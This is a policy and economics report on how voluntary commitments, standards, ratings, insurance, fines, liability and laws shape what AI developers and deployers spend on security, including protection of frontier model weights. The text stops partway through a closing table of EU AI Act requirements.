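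That argument works better for pausing than for protecting model weights. If Anthropic has the only model that can design a new pathogen, SL4 protection would benefit the public whatever its competitors do. Once several companies have such a model, a thief can try the least protected one, so Anthropic's extra spending does less to protect the public. The case for acting alone is therefore strongest while a developer is ahead, which is also when it has the most to lose by slowing down.

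An earlier change, in May 2025, narrowed the range of threats that Anthropic promised to resist. According to Anthropic's revision log (2026), the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of ASL-3 security. The previous text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That same month, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its newest model would help someone develop biological weapons.

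ASL-3 is not the same as SL3, despite the similar name. Many of the controls that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in 2024 are on RAND's SL3 list, including approval by several people, sweeps of its premises and decoys to expose intruders. But Anthropic excluded sophisticated insider threats from ASL-3, and RAND's definition of SL3 has no such exception.

Other developers' promises are hard to compare with these because the companies refer to different documents. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on sources including NIST's catalogue of controls, an accountants' audit standard, guidance from the US National Security Agency, ISO/IEC 42001 and RAND's levels. Some of these describe technical defences and others management, so a company can truthfully cite one without saying which attackers it could stop.

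The companies also differ in how firmly they support confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework specifies it for the company's highest-risk models. OpenAI has called for extending this kind of protection to AI chips, and Anthropic co-wrote a paper on how to build it, but neither of these sets a requirement for the company's own models.

For Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, deciding whether to publish them matters more than deciding how to protect them. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model once its weights are public, and argues that developers should consider before release whether a model's risks justify controlling access. Leaks can also make weights public without the developer's consent. RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, and cites incidents at Meta and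 Mistral.

### What a promise is worth if the company can change it

Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect. Not all the changes loosened it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outsiders who review Anthropic's risk reports. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching security research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. But it describes the goals in its security roadmap as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

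Even a promise of this kind is useful. Anthropic publishes revisions to its policy, so outsiders can see that a footnote about insiders changed. It also has a procedure for employees to report breaches. A written policy also gives a company a standard against which to report its failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed, among other shortfalls, that some evaluations were three days late and that others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

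A promise that a company can revise is least reliable when keeping it becomes expensive. SL4 takes two to three years to build, but a company can rewrite its policy in weeks. Anyone who relies on the promise, such as a government deciding whether to legislate, has to guess whether the company will keep it until the work is done.

Another weakness of promises that depend on competitors is that developers can keep them without improving security. Suppose two developers each promise to reach SL4 if the other does. Both keep their promises even if neither reaches it. For both to build the protection, each needs evidence of what the other is doing, but companies prefer to hide security details. An independent auditor could supply that evidence without publishing the details. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and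 judge their safety arguments.

### Controls without a standard

An auditor would also need something to audit against. Mitch and colleagues took the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 and compared them with five existing documents: NIST's SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27002, the payment card industry's standard, and guidance from two US security agencies. These are the most critical measures for which they found no explicit standard:

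| Area | Controls that lack detailed standards |
|---|---|
| Storing weights | Training models to resist hostile inputs, screening inputs and outputs, monitoring interactions with the weights, new hardware protections such as confidential computing |
| Model resilience | Detecting malicious outputs, reconstructing outputs |
| Hardware | Continuous checks for compromise on every device with access |
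| Security tools | High-quality decoys, and monitoring systems that most employees cannot access |
| Testing | Automated and manual attempts to get the weights out |
| Company policy | Deciding which details of the security system are sensitive, vetting investors, putting leak prevention before other goals, four independent layers of security |

A law requiring developers to follow existing cybersecurity standards would therefore miss much of what makes a frontier developer different from an ordinary technology company. Mitch and colleagues want NIST to fill the gaps with help from industry.

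Some gaps need engineering research first. When Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had used confidential computing at the scale that frontier training requires. Other gaps need better definitions. An inspector could ask a company to show that it has four layers of security, but without a test of whether those layers are independent, the company might count four products that all rely on the same administrator. "Putting leak prevention before other goals" is even harder to check, because managers can sign such a policy and then ignore it when a release is late.

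Standards bodies also have to choose between speed and quality. NIST has a pilot project that produces early drafts quickly, but Mitch and colleagues warn that a rushed standard could entrench a practice before anyone knows whether it is the best one. Work on the top security level has begun elsewhere. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a proposed standard for AI data centres threatened by the most capable states.

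### Who should pay for protection against states

Gekker and colleagues tried to work out which of these tasks should come first. Their *AI Security Priorities* began with five interviews, which helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts in each area. They combined the results like this:

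Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions participants had seen. "Effort" includes organisational difficulty as well as money.

| Project | Importance score | Rank for importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
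| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 6th | 0.17 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 7th | 1.74 |

Auditing ranked second of all projects for cost-effectiveness, although the paper leaves it out of the top-ten table for that measure because it already appears in the list for importance. Auditing and partnerships scored almost the same for importance, so the tenfold difference in their cost-effectiveness comes from the formula's denominator, which is about 21 for auditing and 225 for partnerships. The formula assumes that a new project's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of existing ones. That makes sense for guidance documents but less so for a secure data centre, which protects nothing until it is finished, so the difference does not mean that governments should fund audits instead of secure facilities.

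The importance ranks also depend heavily on individual ratings. With 14 raters, changing one rating from 4 to 5 raises a project's average by about 6.4 points. That would lift public-private partnerships from sixth place to fourth, and the opposite change would drop them out of the top ten. The study is good evidence that a group of well-informed people consider both projects important, but not that one is more important than the other.

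Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them are co-founders who own shares. Their disclosure says Irregular could benefit from several of the recommendations, including audits, partnerships and new standards. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had reviewers with no such interests check whether the method favoured the authors' businesses. Participants rather than authors supplied the scores, but the authors found many of these participants through their professional networks. RAND's 2024 report does not provide fully independent support, because one of its authors came from Irregular, then called Pattern Labs.

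The argument for public money does not depend on the scores. Gekker and colleagues argue that each further layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Companies also lack the legal powers or knowledge to provide some protections themselves. A private firm cannot run its own counterintelligence service, and no commercial tester can fully imitate the most capable state attackers. Governments could provide secure sites, share classified warnings, test defences with their own hackers, and pay part of the cost through grants, tax relief or purchasing commitments.

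The Gordon–Loeb formula can illustrate how government cost-sharing might increase a developer's security spending, though Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for national assets. Suppose a theft could cost a developer 80 million dollars and the rest of society 720 million, with v = 0.5 and α = 1 as before. The developer would spend 5.3 million on security, while the best amount for society is 19 million. If the government paid 90% of the cost, the developer would choose a total budget of 19 million, including the government's share.

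However, the government would then pay 17.1 million for 13.7 million of additional security, because it would also be covering money the developer would have spent anyway. If it paid 90% of only the spending above the first 5.3 million, the developer would still choose 19 million and the public would pay 12.3 million. It would be difficult to find out what the developer would have spent, since every developer would have a reason to understate it. A government could avoid this problem by requiring all frontier developers to reach SL3 at their own expense and contributing only to protection above that level. It could also focus its funding on things that no single developer has much reason to buy, such as research on tamper-proof hardware that every developer could use.

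## How voluntary standards change what companies spend

A voluntary standard costs the government much less than paying for a company's security. But it will lead companies to spend more only if following it benefits them financially, or if managers learn from it that they had underestimated a risk. Following a standard can attract customers, win government contracts, lower insurance premiums or protect the company in court.

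### Information

Suppose the example bank's managers think a successful attack on the payment agent would cost the bank 8 million dollars, when the real figure is 20 million. With the same assumptions as before (v = 0.5 and α = 1), they spend 1 million on security. A standard that makes them list everything the agent can do might correct the mistake, and they would then spend 2.16 million. Even with the right figure, they would not spend 5.32 million, the best amount for society, because the rest of the loss falls on other people.

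Many companies lack basic information. The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (May 2024) cites a DSIT survey from the same year in which 39% of businesses said they did not expect specific security features in the AI systems that developers sell, and another 33% were unsure. Developers have little reason to pay for features that customers do not ask about.

### Britain's voluntary code

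The UK government proposed to publish a voluntary code of practice and then turn it into a global standard. It hoped that the code would tell buyers what to expect, give testing companies something to test against, and encourage developers to compete on security. It also considered several alternatives:

| Option | Why the government set it aside |
|---|---|
| Binding requirements | It wanted more evidence and international agreement first |
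| A certification scheme | It wanted industry to lead one, after international agreement |
| A guide in which developers tell customers how they secured a product | It feared burdens and legal liability for companies, and doubted that the guide would improve security |
| Guidance for consumers | It did not want the burden to fall on consumers first |
| An awareness campaign | It thought a code would change more |

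A central problem in this market is that customers cannot see how secure a product is, and the guide for customers addressed this more directly than the other options did. Fear of liability is a weak reason to reject the guide, because a developer that might have to defend its statements in court has a reason to make them accurate.

The consultation drew 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the main question supported the plan, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). The question covered the code and the global standard together, so a "yes" did not necessarily mean a respondent preferred voluntary rules to binding ones. The 11% who said "no" included some who wanted binding rules immediately and others who saw no need for a new standard. Many responses came from trade associations, whose members would have to pay to comply with any binding rules.

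The government also learned little about costs. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few gave figures. DSIT said it believed good security costs less than a successful attack. That may be true for many companies, but if it were true for all of them and they knew it, they would pay for good security without a code.

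DSIT published the final code in January 2025, with an implementation guide. It added a thirteenth principle to the draft, on retiring AI systems. It also deleted a requirement to plan regular security audits and updates, because other parts of the code dealt with updates. DSIT took the code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, less than eleven months later.

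In the same response, the government promised, in addition to the code, binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", but nearly two years later it had not introduced them.

### What sellers of AI security report about their customers

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, published in July 2026, includes a survey of 50 companies that sell AI security in the UK. Of these, 92% knew the code, and 50% said they referred to it when creating or selling services. The second figure is fairly strong evidence of influence, because interviewers asked which guidelines the companies used before mentioning the code.

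But only 16% said they referred to the code when dealing with clients. Those who knew the code or the ETSI standard rated its expected influence on their products at an average of 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Some who gave high scores said it mainly confirmed what they already did, so a code can be well known and widely used without increasing what companies spend.

Forty-seven security companies answered a survey question about what non-financial support would help them offer more AI security services. Of these, 70% chose a substantial increase in client demand and 51% (about 24 companies) chose legislation. A law that forced others to buy security would increase these companies' sales whether or not it made anyone safer. The question was also about expanding their own business, not about what would best protect the public.

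The sellers' explanations for weak demand are more useful, though they too come from interested parties and small samples. The sellers said that some clients do not treat AI security as a priority, some underestimate the danger of a breach, and others think their existing protection is enough. Better information might persuade the last two groups. It would do less to persuade a client that understands the risk and has reasonably concluded that others will bear most of it.

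The sellers estimated that 35% of their AI security services cost a typical client nothing, while 37% cost at least £50,000 a year. DSIT concludes that cost is unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations, which is hard to reconcile with the 37% figure. DSIT also suggests more publicity, incentives or enforcement to increase use of the code. The survey does not measure customers' spending, so it cannot show whether the code increased it.

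### Japan's star ratings

A certificate can create demand for security by letting buyers compare companies. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is setting up a scheme to rate the general cybersecurity of companies that supply other companies. A company can earn three stars by declaring that it has basic protections and having a security expert confirm the declaration. Four or five stars require independent certification. A public register will show the results.

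*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to this scheme. In their model, a rating reduces a company's expected losses, partly because some attackers avoid companies with good ratings. It also lets the company keep selling to buyers who refuse suppliers without stars. This benefit grows as more of the market adopts the scheme.

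| Rating | Spending needed | Most profit available from buyers who use ratings | Share of the market that must adopt the scheme before this rating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars | 60,000 | 100,000 | 11% |
| Four stars | 75,000 | 120,000 | 66% |
| Five stars | 105,000 | 150,000 | 98% |

In this example, a company would spend about 38,700 without the scheme. Earning three stars would cost it another 21,300 and reduce its expected losses by about 10,800, leaving 10,500 for new business to cover. That business would be worth 100,000 if the whole market used the ratings, so the rating pays for itself once about 11% of the market uses them. Kanai and Matsuura chose numbers that made the ratings compete closely, so the 11% is an illustration, not a forecast for Japan.

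A scheme that starts below this point may never grow, because each company waits for others to join. Governments can help by requiring their own suppliers to have a rating. Moving companies from three stars to four is harder, because three stars are already enough to stay in the market and the fourth adds at most 20,000 in profit.

Making the lowest rating cheaper can therefore discourage companies from earning a higher one. If three stars cost 50,000 instead of 60,000, more companies join, but the fourth star now costs another 25,000. The fourth star reduces expected losses by about 4,400, and the extra business it brings in can't cover the remaining 20,600. Companies then stop at three stars, which Kanai and Matsuura call the "checkbox compliance trap".

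They treat the lower cost as a smaller investment in security, so the result does not apply directly to a subsidy that leaves the protection unchanged. With a subsidy of 10,000, the trap would depend on whether companies kept the money when they moved up to four stars. If they lost it, they would still stop at three. If they kept it, the fourth star would cost the same additional 15,000 as before, and the 66% threshold would not change. A government that wants to help small companies reach a basic standard should therefore let them keep the subsidy when they go further.

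Once the scheme is running, researchers can compare breaches at companies with different ratings. But high ratings could attract some attackers. Kanai and Matsuura warn that hackers working for a state may take five stars as a sign that a company has something valuable to steal.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a similar but simpler certificate backed by the UK government, confirms that an organisation has basic protections such as firewalls, access controls and prompt software updates. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

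The certificate may have caused only part of this difference, because careful companies are more likely to apply for one. Suppose the certificate has no effect, careful companies make one claim a year per 100 policies, and careless companies make 13. If every careful company got a certificate and no careless one did, certified companies would make 92% fewer claims than uncertified ones. Real companies don't divide so neatly, and basic controls do stop common attacks, so the true effect is probably well above zero, but nobody can calculate its size from the 92% figure.

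Size and insurance cover could also distort the comparison. Small British organisations that certify their whole business can get a basic insurance policy with the certificate. Some of them would not have bought insurance otherwise, and they may face less risk than companies that did buy it, or may forget that they can claim.

Researchers could get a much better answer about whether certification reduces breaches by offering it free to a random half of a group of volunteer companies and comparing the two halves' breaches. They could also study companies that got certified only because a government contract required it. These companies did not seek certification out of caution, though winning the contract could change their risks in other ways.

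Cyber Essentials does not cover prompt injection or poisoned training data. It may still help companies that deploy AI, since many AI breaches begin with ordinary security weaknesses, but the claims data cannot show that a certificate for AI security would work as well.

### Where insurance stops helping

An insurer can encourage security by charging companies less if they protect themselves. Without such discounts, insurance can reduce security. If the example bank could insure its whole potential loss of 20 million at a fixed price, further spending on security would save it nothing.

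If the insurer could observe the bank's security and cut the premium by exactly the fall in expected claims, the bank would again choose 2.16 million. Insurance would then spread the risk without weakening the bank's incentive, but it would not make the bank consider the other 60 million of losses to society. The bank would consider those losses only if it were liable for them and the policy covered them.

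Insurers also need claims to be reasonably independent. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will probably get around ten. If the banks all rent the same model and one weakness affects them all, there might be a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The average is still ten, but 1,000 claims in one year could bankrupt the insurer. It may therefore charge much more, exclude AI attacks or ask the government to cover the largest losses.

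### Public purchasing

The example bank would be 1.58 million dollars worse off if it spent the amount on security that is best for society. If a city offered to move its payroll accounts to the bank on condition that it spent that amount, the bank would gain by accepting as long as the contract earned it more than 1.58 million dollars in profit. The city would have to pay higher fees only if competition had already pushed the profit on the contract below that level.

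Purchasing conditions work best when the government is a large customer and the company cannot easily separate its government and private business. If it can, it might build a secure version of its software for the government and sell a weaker one to everyone else. The conditions also have little effect if officials cannot refuse a supplier. An agency that depends on one company's AI may accept a poor security report.

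One suggestion in the British survey of sellers was to put the AI code into purchasing rules. The UK government could model this on Cyber Essentials, which it already requires for some contracts. But a condition based on EN 304 223 would need to specify more than the standard's name, because a company could meet all the requirements while ignoring the recommendations on human oversight.

### Safe harbours

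Under Ohio's 2018 safe harbour law, a company can defend itself against certain lawsuits over data breaches by showing that its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework.

The effect depends on how much liability the company had to begin with and how demanding the standard is. Suppose a court would make the example bank compensate everyone harmed by an attack, so that it faced the full potential loss of 80 million. It would then spend 5.32 million, the best amount for society. Now suppose a safe harbour removes its liability to others if it meets a particular standard:

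| Cost of meeting the standard | What the bank spends | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 5.32 million | 8% |
| 3 million | 3 million | 12.5% |
| 5.32 million | 5.32 million | 8% |
| 8 million | 8 million | 6% |

With the 3 million standard, the safe harbour makes customers less safe than full liability would. The 8 million standard makes the bank spend more than is worthwhile for society. The bank would be willing to spend up to about 10.8 million to escape liability. Even if the standard is set exactly right, victims of the remaining attacks lose their compensation.

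A safe harbour offers companies little if victims can rarely win in court, so it will not change much. This probably applies to a frontier developer whose stolen model helps someone make a weapon, because a claimant would struggle to show which model the attacker used and where it came from.

### The argument for incentives

Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, wants the government to combine several of these rewards: purchasing preferences, safe harbours, tax relief, grants for smaller organisations and a public backstop for insurers. Private companies now face attacks by foreign states, their budgets were never meant to cover defence against them, and much of the benefit of their security goes to others. A company would have to meet a realistic security test to earn a reward, which would have to suit its industry and be large enough to change its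 behaviour.

Incentives make economic sense. The example bank's extra spending would benefit others by 4.74 million but leave the bank 1.58 million worse off. A reward of, say, 2 million would therefore leave everyone better off, provided the government could verify the result. Incentives also suit small operators, such as rural utilities, that may want better security but lack the money.

However, the same externality could justify a binding rule. The main difference is who pays, and Clinton represents companies that would prefer not to pay. Clinton would accept new regulation if it passes a cost-benefit test, avoids duplication and expires if it later fails the test. These conditions are reasonable, but a tax break should have to pass the same test, because it can pay companies for security they would have bought anyway.

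The test for qualifying matters even more. Clinton bases it partly on a handbook for company directors that the alliance wrote with the National Association of Corporate Directors, and says that PwC, MIT and the World Economic Forum have found its practices effective. The handbook's principles include treating cyber risk as a matter for the board, giving directors access to experts and estimating the company's financial exposure. A board could follow all these principles and still allow an AI agent to send payments to any recipient. Clinton's proposal also lists more concrete measures, such as testing deployed systems with simulated attacks and reporting AI incidents, which would be a better basis for a reward.

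### Enforcing a company's own promises

A company that claims to follow a voluntary standard may become legally bound to follow it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about security. In 2020 it accused the video-calling company Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption that Zoom did not provide. The settlement required Zoom to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it.

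In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Neither step means that a company broke the law, and many safety incidents are not security failures.

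This kind of enforcement could make voluntary commitments much more credible, because a developer that ignored its published policy would face legal risk. It also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to weaken the policy. "We will protect our weights against criminal groups" is easier to enforce than "we aim to maintain strong security", so a cautious company will prefer the vaguer wording. The company could also publish nothing, although the FTC might still treat very poor security as unfair if it caused consumers substantial harm.

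Consumer protection law works better for deployers than for frontier developers. If the example bank advertises that a customer must approve every new payee, the FTC's counterpart in its country can test the claim and identify the customers it misled. But people harmed by the misuse of a stolen frontier model may never have seen the developer's policy.

### A voluntary framework under pressure

The US government has mostly avoided binding security rules for AI. Its national cyber strategy of March 2026 lists six priorities, including simplifying cyber regulation and securing critical infrastructure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), the strategy promises companies new incentives to identify and disrupt attackers' networks, which is different from securing their own AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's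 Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the six priorities mirrors earlier government policies. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, told its members in *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* that they faced no new regulatory obligations.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to run classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

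Commentators disagreed about whether the order's voluntary approach was enough. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order created a workable structure but should have made it mandatory. Another analysis, at Just Security, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have done so without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The law firm Ropes & Gray already saw "mandatory implications" in the order, a phrase from the title of its client alert, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

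The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards, rather than formal tests or agreed thresholds. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

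The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders still do not know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion, but Conner has led technology policy at that left-leaning think tank, so the two sources are hardly independent. The sequence of events supports their description better than the order's wording does, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has a strong reason to take part even if participation is officially voluntary.

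Pressure is a poor way to guide investment, though it can change behaviour quickly. A developer deciding whether to spend 50 million dollars on isolated storage for its weights needs to know whether that will satisfy the government, but here the tests are classified, the framework is secret and the penalty may depend on an official's judgement after release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also criticises the secrecy. The government has good reason to hide test questions that could help attackers, but it could still publish the rules for who must take part and what happens if a model fails.

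The order also does little to protect model weights. Its tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, and its rules on confidentiality and insider risk cover the access that developers give the government, so a developer could cooperate fully and still store its weights insecurely. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework does not cover open models, which anyone can already download.

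### Starting voluntary and becoming mandatory

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in which participation would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. The voluntary period could let engineers test the requirements and remove the ones that do not work before any company faces a penalty. Developers would still know that they would eventually have to meet the rest.

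An expected mandate can raise spending before it takes effect. SL4 security takes two to three years to build, so developers who believe a body will require it in three years have to start almost immediately. If they think the mandatory stage may never come, waiting is cheaper, and they also have a reason to use the voluntary stage to argue for weaker requirements. The body would need members who do not work for large developers, because those developers could probably send the most staff to its meetings.

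Britain has taken this route with internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and smart speakers. It published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in 2018, and a law making security requirements enforceable took effect in 2024. The first mandatory rules covered only three subjects: default passwords, ways to report security flaws, and telling buyers how long a product will receive updates. These rules are sensible and easy for a regulator to check, but they took more than five years to introduce. A body for frontier AI could move faster if the law that created it set a date for the switch to mandatory rules and named the first requirements, such as SL3 protection for specified models by the end of 2028.

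## How binding requirements change what companies spend

A law that names a security level and a deadline will change a company's budget only if the company expects someone to check and expects noncompliance to cost more than the security. Many binding requirements for AI are weak on one of these points. Some let the company decide what counts as adequate protection, and the most detailed European rules do not apply until December 2027 or later.

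### From a duty to a budget line

A binding requirement needs a duty, a standard that gives the duty its content, a check and a penalty. For the example bank's payment agent, they might look like this:

| Part | Example | What the bank can do if this part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Secure any AI system that can move money | Ignore the subject |
| Standard | Customers confirm new payees, the agent has a daily payment cap, and outsiders test it every year | Call its present spending adequate |
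| Check | An inspector sends the agent forged invoices | Put off the work |
| Penalty | A fine, or an order to switch the agent off | Treat the inspector's report as advice |

The standard matters most when a company sets its budget. A finance director cannot price "appropriate security", and the bank's lawyers could argue that it means spending 2.16 million dollars, the amount that minimises the bank's own costs. If the standard instead requires a confirmation screen, a payment cap and a yearly test, engineers can estimate the cost. If the total is 5.32 million dollars, the bank knows how much to include in next year's budget and has a reason to include it.

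A strict penalty does not raise spending if the standard it enforces requires little. If a regulator adopted EN 304 223 unchanged, the bank could comply while still spending 2.16 million, however large the fine for breaking the rule.

### How large a fine has to be

Raising its spending from 2.16 to 5.32 million costs the bank 3.16 million and saves it 1.58 million in expected losses, so complying costs it 1.58 million net. If p is the chance that a regulator detects the shortfall and F is the fine, a bank that cares only about money complies when:

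p × F > 1.58 million

With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 15.8 million.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.58 |
| 50% | 3.16 |
| 10% | 15.8 |
| 2% | 79 |

A regulator can rely on frequent inspections with modest fines or rare inspections with enormous fines. Frequent inspections cost the public more, but the smaller fines are easier to defend in court. A court may hesitate to fine a bank 79 million for a missing confirmation screen that no thief has yet exploited, and a bank that expects this will take the threat less seriously.

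Vague rules make the problem worse, because a company that has done the work may still be penalised for not doing enough. Suppose inspectors fine 10% of the banks that spend too little and, by mistake, 5% of those that comply. Complying then reduces the chance of a fine by only five percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 31.6 million to make complying worthwhile. Rules precise enough to prevent those mistakes would halve the fine needed.

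A fine could also grow with the size of the shortfall. The last dollar of the required $5.32 million saves the bank only 25 cents, so the expected fine for leaving it out must be at least 75 cents. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the regulator has to charge at least $7.50 for every dollar of missing security. A bank that stays at $2.16 million would then owe $23.7 million if caught, which is more than the flat fine needed. But a flat fine that is slightly too low has no effect, while a proportional fine of $5 per missing dollar would still raise the bank's spending to about $3.47 million.

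Many regulators look closely only after a breach. Suppose that criminals are certain to attack the bank, and that an investigation follows every successful attack and always finds any shortfall. A flat fine then has to exceed about 11.3 million, which is lower than 15.8 million because the attack succeeds 16% of the time when the bank spends 2.16 million. But the regulator learns of the weakness after the customers have lost their money.

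No fine is large enough to make some companies protect their models as well as society would want. For the owners of the $20 million biology start-up, a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is an expected loss of at most $2 million, while that level of protection costs about $16.5 million net. A regulator would have to check the company's security before it trains the model, or at least before it stores the finished weights.

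Suspension can be more persuasive than a fine for a company that has plenty of money. If the payment agent earns the bank 40 million a year, switching it off for five months costs the bank about 16.7 million. The regulator also doesn't have to estimate the right fine, since the bank will fix the agent as fast as it can to get it switched back on. But customers lose the service too, and a regulator may be reluctant to switch off something that thousands of people depend on.

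### Fines, minimum standards and liability

In the simple model, a minimum standard, a fine and liability can all lead the bank to spend 5.32 million. They go wrong in different ways:

| Instrument | What has to go right | What the bank spends if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | The regulator knows the right level and enforces it | 4 million if the regulator sets the minimum there |
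| Fine after each successful attack | The fine equals the harm to others | 4 million if the fine is half the harm |
| Liability | Victims recover everything they lost | 4 million if they recover half, 2.6 million if they recover a tenth |

A fine and an equal amount of compensation have the same effect on a bank's budget, but fines usually go to the state and compensation goes to the victims. Bank customers can often prove their losses with account statements, while people harmed by the use of a stolen frontier model rarely have such proof. This strengthens the case for holding frontier developers to a minimum standard, even though the right level is harder to determine.

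These comparisons assume that the bank responds only by changing its security budget. *Regulating Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (Lam and Seifert, 2023) also covers the company's decision whether to share its customers' data with another company. The example bank faces this choice with its model supplier. Sending the supplier complete account histories might make the agent more useful, but hackers who broke into the bank could then attack the supplier too.

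In the model, the company chooses a level of security, s. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − s, and security costs s²/2. Customers' valuations of the service are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A successful attack does damage η per customer at the company, which the company bears. If the company has shared the data, customers bear further damage φη at the second company. Some customers take this risk into account when deciding whether to sign up, and Lam and Seifert call the rest naive.

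If the company doesn't share data, it chooses the first of these levels, while the second is best for society given how the company sets its price:

Company's choice: s = η(1 − η) / (2 − η²)

Best for society: s = 3η(1 − η) / (4 − 3η²)

With η at one-third, the company stops about 11.8% of attacks, when stopping 18.2% would be better. It falls short even though it pays for all the damage, because it has power over prices. Better security makes the service more valuable, but in this model the company keeps two-thirds of the gain and its customers get the rest. Making a company liable for every loss may therefore still leave it spending too little on security.

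A minimum standard of 0.182 closes that gap, but it can also make the company more likely to share its data. A company that shares data has more to protect, so it would buy more security even without the standard. If it must buy that security whether or not it shares, the cost is no longer a reason not to share.

The effect can be small. Suppose half the customers understand the risk, φ is two-thirds and η is still one-third. Without a standard, the company shares data if doing so earns it more than about 0.096 per customer. The standard lowers that threshold to 0.091. Sharing benefits society only if it is worth at least 0.13, so the company shares too readily in both cases, and the standard makes this only slightly worse.

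Lam and Seifert also consider making the company liable for the damage at both companies. Security rises but still doesn't reach the best level. The company also raises its price, which drives away customers who would have benefited from the service. In their model, this wider liability leaves society better off only if it stops the company from sharing data. In one example, η is 0.15, φ is 0.5 and sharing is worth 0.04. If the company is liable only for the damage at its own business, it shares data when fewer than 58% of customers understand the risk. If it is liable for the damage at both, it shares only when sharing is worth more than 0.07, so it stops.

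Disclosure works less well than one might expect. When more customers understand the risk and the company keeps sharing, some leave, and the company doesn't improve its security enough to make up for the loss. If the company stops sharing, society gains, even though the company cuts its security spending because it has less to protect.

Precautions by customers can have a similar drawback, because a company spends less on security when its customers can protect themselves and the damage from an attack is small. If customers checked every new payee, the example bank would have less reason to filter invoices. Checking payees would probably still be worthwhile, since it stops forgeries that no filter can recognise.

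Lam and Seifert chose simple functions to make their equations solvable, so their percentages are not forecasts. They also count fines as part of the liability rule, so the model does not show whether fines or liability works better. The model implies that a rule about the bank's own defences should also cover the data the bank sends to suppliers.

### What the law requires

Most of the binding European rules that affect AI security require controls, while the American state laws mainly require large frontier developers to publish a plan and follow it. Nearly all of the laws below also require companies to report incidents, but none is limited to disclosure.

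| Law | Type of requirement | When it applies | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (high-risk systems) | Controls | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general models) | Controls and incident reports | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
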